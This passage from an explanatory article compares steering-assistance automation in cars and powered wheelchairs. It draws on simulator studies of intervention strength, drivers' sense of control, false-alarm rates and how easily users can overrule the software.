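| Gentle, attentive | 22% | 26% | 6% | 46% |
| Intermediate, attentive | 15% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
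| Aggressive, attentive | 7% | 16% | 5% | 72% |
| Gentle, distracted | 81% | 18% | 0% | 1% |
| Intermediate, distracted | 30% | 37% | 3% | 30% |
| Aggressive, distracted | 17% | 29% | 3% | 51% |

(The published table lists 12 crashes for attentive drivers with gentle help, but its totals imply 22, the number used here.)

Aggressive help led to the fewest crashes in both states. Distraction lowered the share of safe outcomes by 21 percentage points with aggressive help, compared with 45 with gentle help. But participants liked aggressive help least and were most satisfied with the intermediate setting. Their ratings of its strength suggested they would have preferred something between gentle and intermediate.

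The comparison with unaided driving is less informative. Drivers lost control at some point in every unaided drive, but the researchers left those drives out of their statistical analysis. Sarabia and colleagues later describe this result as drivers crashing 100 percent of the time, although they acknowledge that they cannot say every encounter ended in a crash or lane departure.

The software also drove alone past five motorcycles at each force setting. It avoided all of them safely with intermediate and aggressive force, so the drivers' own steering often made the outcome worse. With gentle force, it passed all five within 20 cm. Attentive drivers with gentle help did better than that in 46 percent of cases, but they crashed in 22 percent. The software's perfect record comes from very few simulator trials, in which it presumably received the motorcycle's exact position, whereas a real car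 would have to detect the motorcycle first.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator in Delft. The drivers overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h while the software steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider. In one condition, the driver and the software turned the wheel together. In the other, a torque of 0.2 N·m from the driver switched the software's steering off, and the software resumed steering only after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

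Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering torque conflicted with the software's. They also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. The force that saves a distracted driver in the Spanish experiment could therefore hold an attentive driver on a collision course if the software misses a hazard. The right strength depends on how often the software is right when it disagrees with the driver, as it does for a wheelchair whose software has the wrong goal.

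### Speed, lanes and close contact

A car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) needs 44 m to stop if it starts braking after 0.2 s and slows at 8 m/s². By the same formula, the wheelchair in the earlier example needed 0.24 m at indoor speed. Braking may not protect the car's driver, because an oncoming motorcycle would still be moving toward the car.

An indoor wheelchair can nearly always stop in time if its sensors detect the obstacle, so its software can slow or stop the chair whenever the data are unclear. A false alarm usually delays the driver by only a few seconds. A car that brakes hard or swerves for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a crash, so a car's guardian system needs stronger evidence before it acts. Evasive steering, which a car needs at speed, would seldom be worth the risk in an indoor wheelchair.

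Lanes make it easier for the software to infer what the driver wants. The Spanish software needed only two paths, the normal one and one along the edge of the lane, and no list of destinations. It could also assume that every driver wanted to avoid the motorcycle. When a wheelchair driver in a room turns away from the expected path, it may be a mistake or the start of an approach to a desk. Lanes don't always indicate what a driver intends, though, since the drivers in Delft had to cross into the opposite lane to overtake.

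A rule that treats closeness as danger works much better on a road than in a home, because car drivers rarely want to be close to anything except when parking. Sarabia and colleagues counted any pass within 20 cm as a near miss. By that standard, even a perfect run through the narrow gaps of the first Rennes trial would have been a series of near misses, and wheelchair users often want to get closer still, such as when they pull up to a desk.

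### Drivers who can take over

A guardian relies on the driver for most of the trip. Most countries require people to pass a test before they drive a car alone, whereas powered-wheelchair users usually need no licence and depend on clinicians to assess and train them. The Delft researchers accepted only people who had held a licence for at least a year. A licence lets a guardian's designers assume some basic skill, though it does not guarantee good driving.

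Wheelchair designers often can't assume that the user can drive safely alone. Under Toyota's division, someone who can't would get chauffeur automation, but many wheelchair users want to keep steering. They need something between guardian and chauffeur automation that lets them drive and helps with the parts they can't do safely alone.

Wheelchair users and car drivers also differ in their ability to overrule the software. Six newton metres may be a reasonable limit for a car driver with two strong arms, but a wheelchair user who tires easily may be unable to overcome even a much smaller torque, and a sip-and-puff switch gives no way to push harder. Most wheelchair drivers also can't feel the correction in their hands, whereas a car driver can feel it through the steering wheel. Wheelchair designers can use the Spanish experiment's method of measuring safety and acceptance at several strengths,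 but they would have to find the right strength for each driver.

Toyota's account of why crashes happen applies to both cars and wheelchairs. A driver's capability changes with skill, fatigue and distraction, and the difficulty of driving changes with the surroundings. A crash becomes likely when the difficulty exceeds the driver's capability. This mismatch is rare for most car drivers, but a wheelchair user with tremor may face it at every doorway.

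### Rare emergencies and everyday doorways

Suppose a motorist drives 15,000 km and has one real emergency a year, while the guardian wrongly detects an emergency once every 10,000 km on average. The car then intervenes about 2.5 times a year, and 1.5 of those interventions are false alarms. Even a very low error rate can make most interventions unnecessary, so designers have good reason to make the guardian intervene only when an emergency is nearly certain.

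Suppose a wheelchair user needs help at 40 doorways a day, and the software misjudges one in a hundred. The driver would have to deal with a wrong intervention about every two and a half days, so she needs a quick way to reject the help. If the software waited until a crash was imminent, it would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would act too late to line the chair up with the door.

Comfort also matters more when corrections are frequent. Sarabia and colleagues suggest that drivers might accept a stronger correction in daily life because emergencies are so rare. That is plausible for cars, where a driver may feel the aggressive setting once in several years, but a wheelchair user would feel it dozens of times a day. The experiment's participants were closer to the wheelchair user's position, since each met about 27 recorded motorcycles in a short period. Their preference for milder help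 may therefore be a better guide to help at doorways than to emergency help in cars.

A guardian in a car rarely intervenes, so drivers get plenty of unaided practice between emergencies but little chance to learn how it behaves. It therefore has to work for someone who has never felt it intervene before. Wheelchair users who get help at every doorway can get to know it well and adapt their steering to it, but they may get hardly any practice without it.

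A wheelchair can still use a guardian for the emergencies that remain, as CARMEN did with the safeguard underneath its blend.
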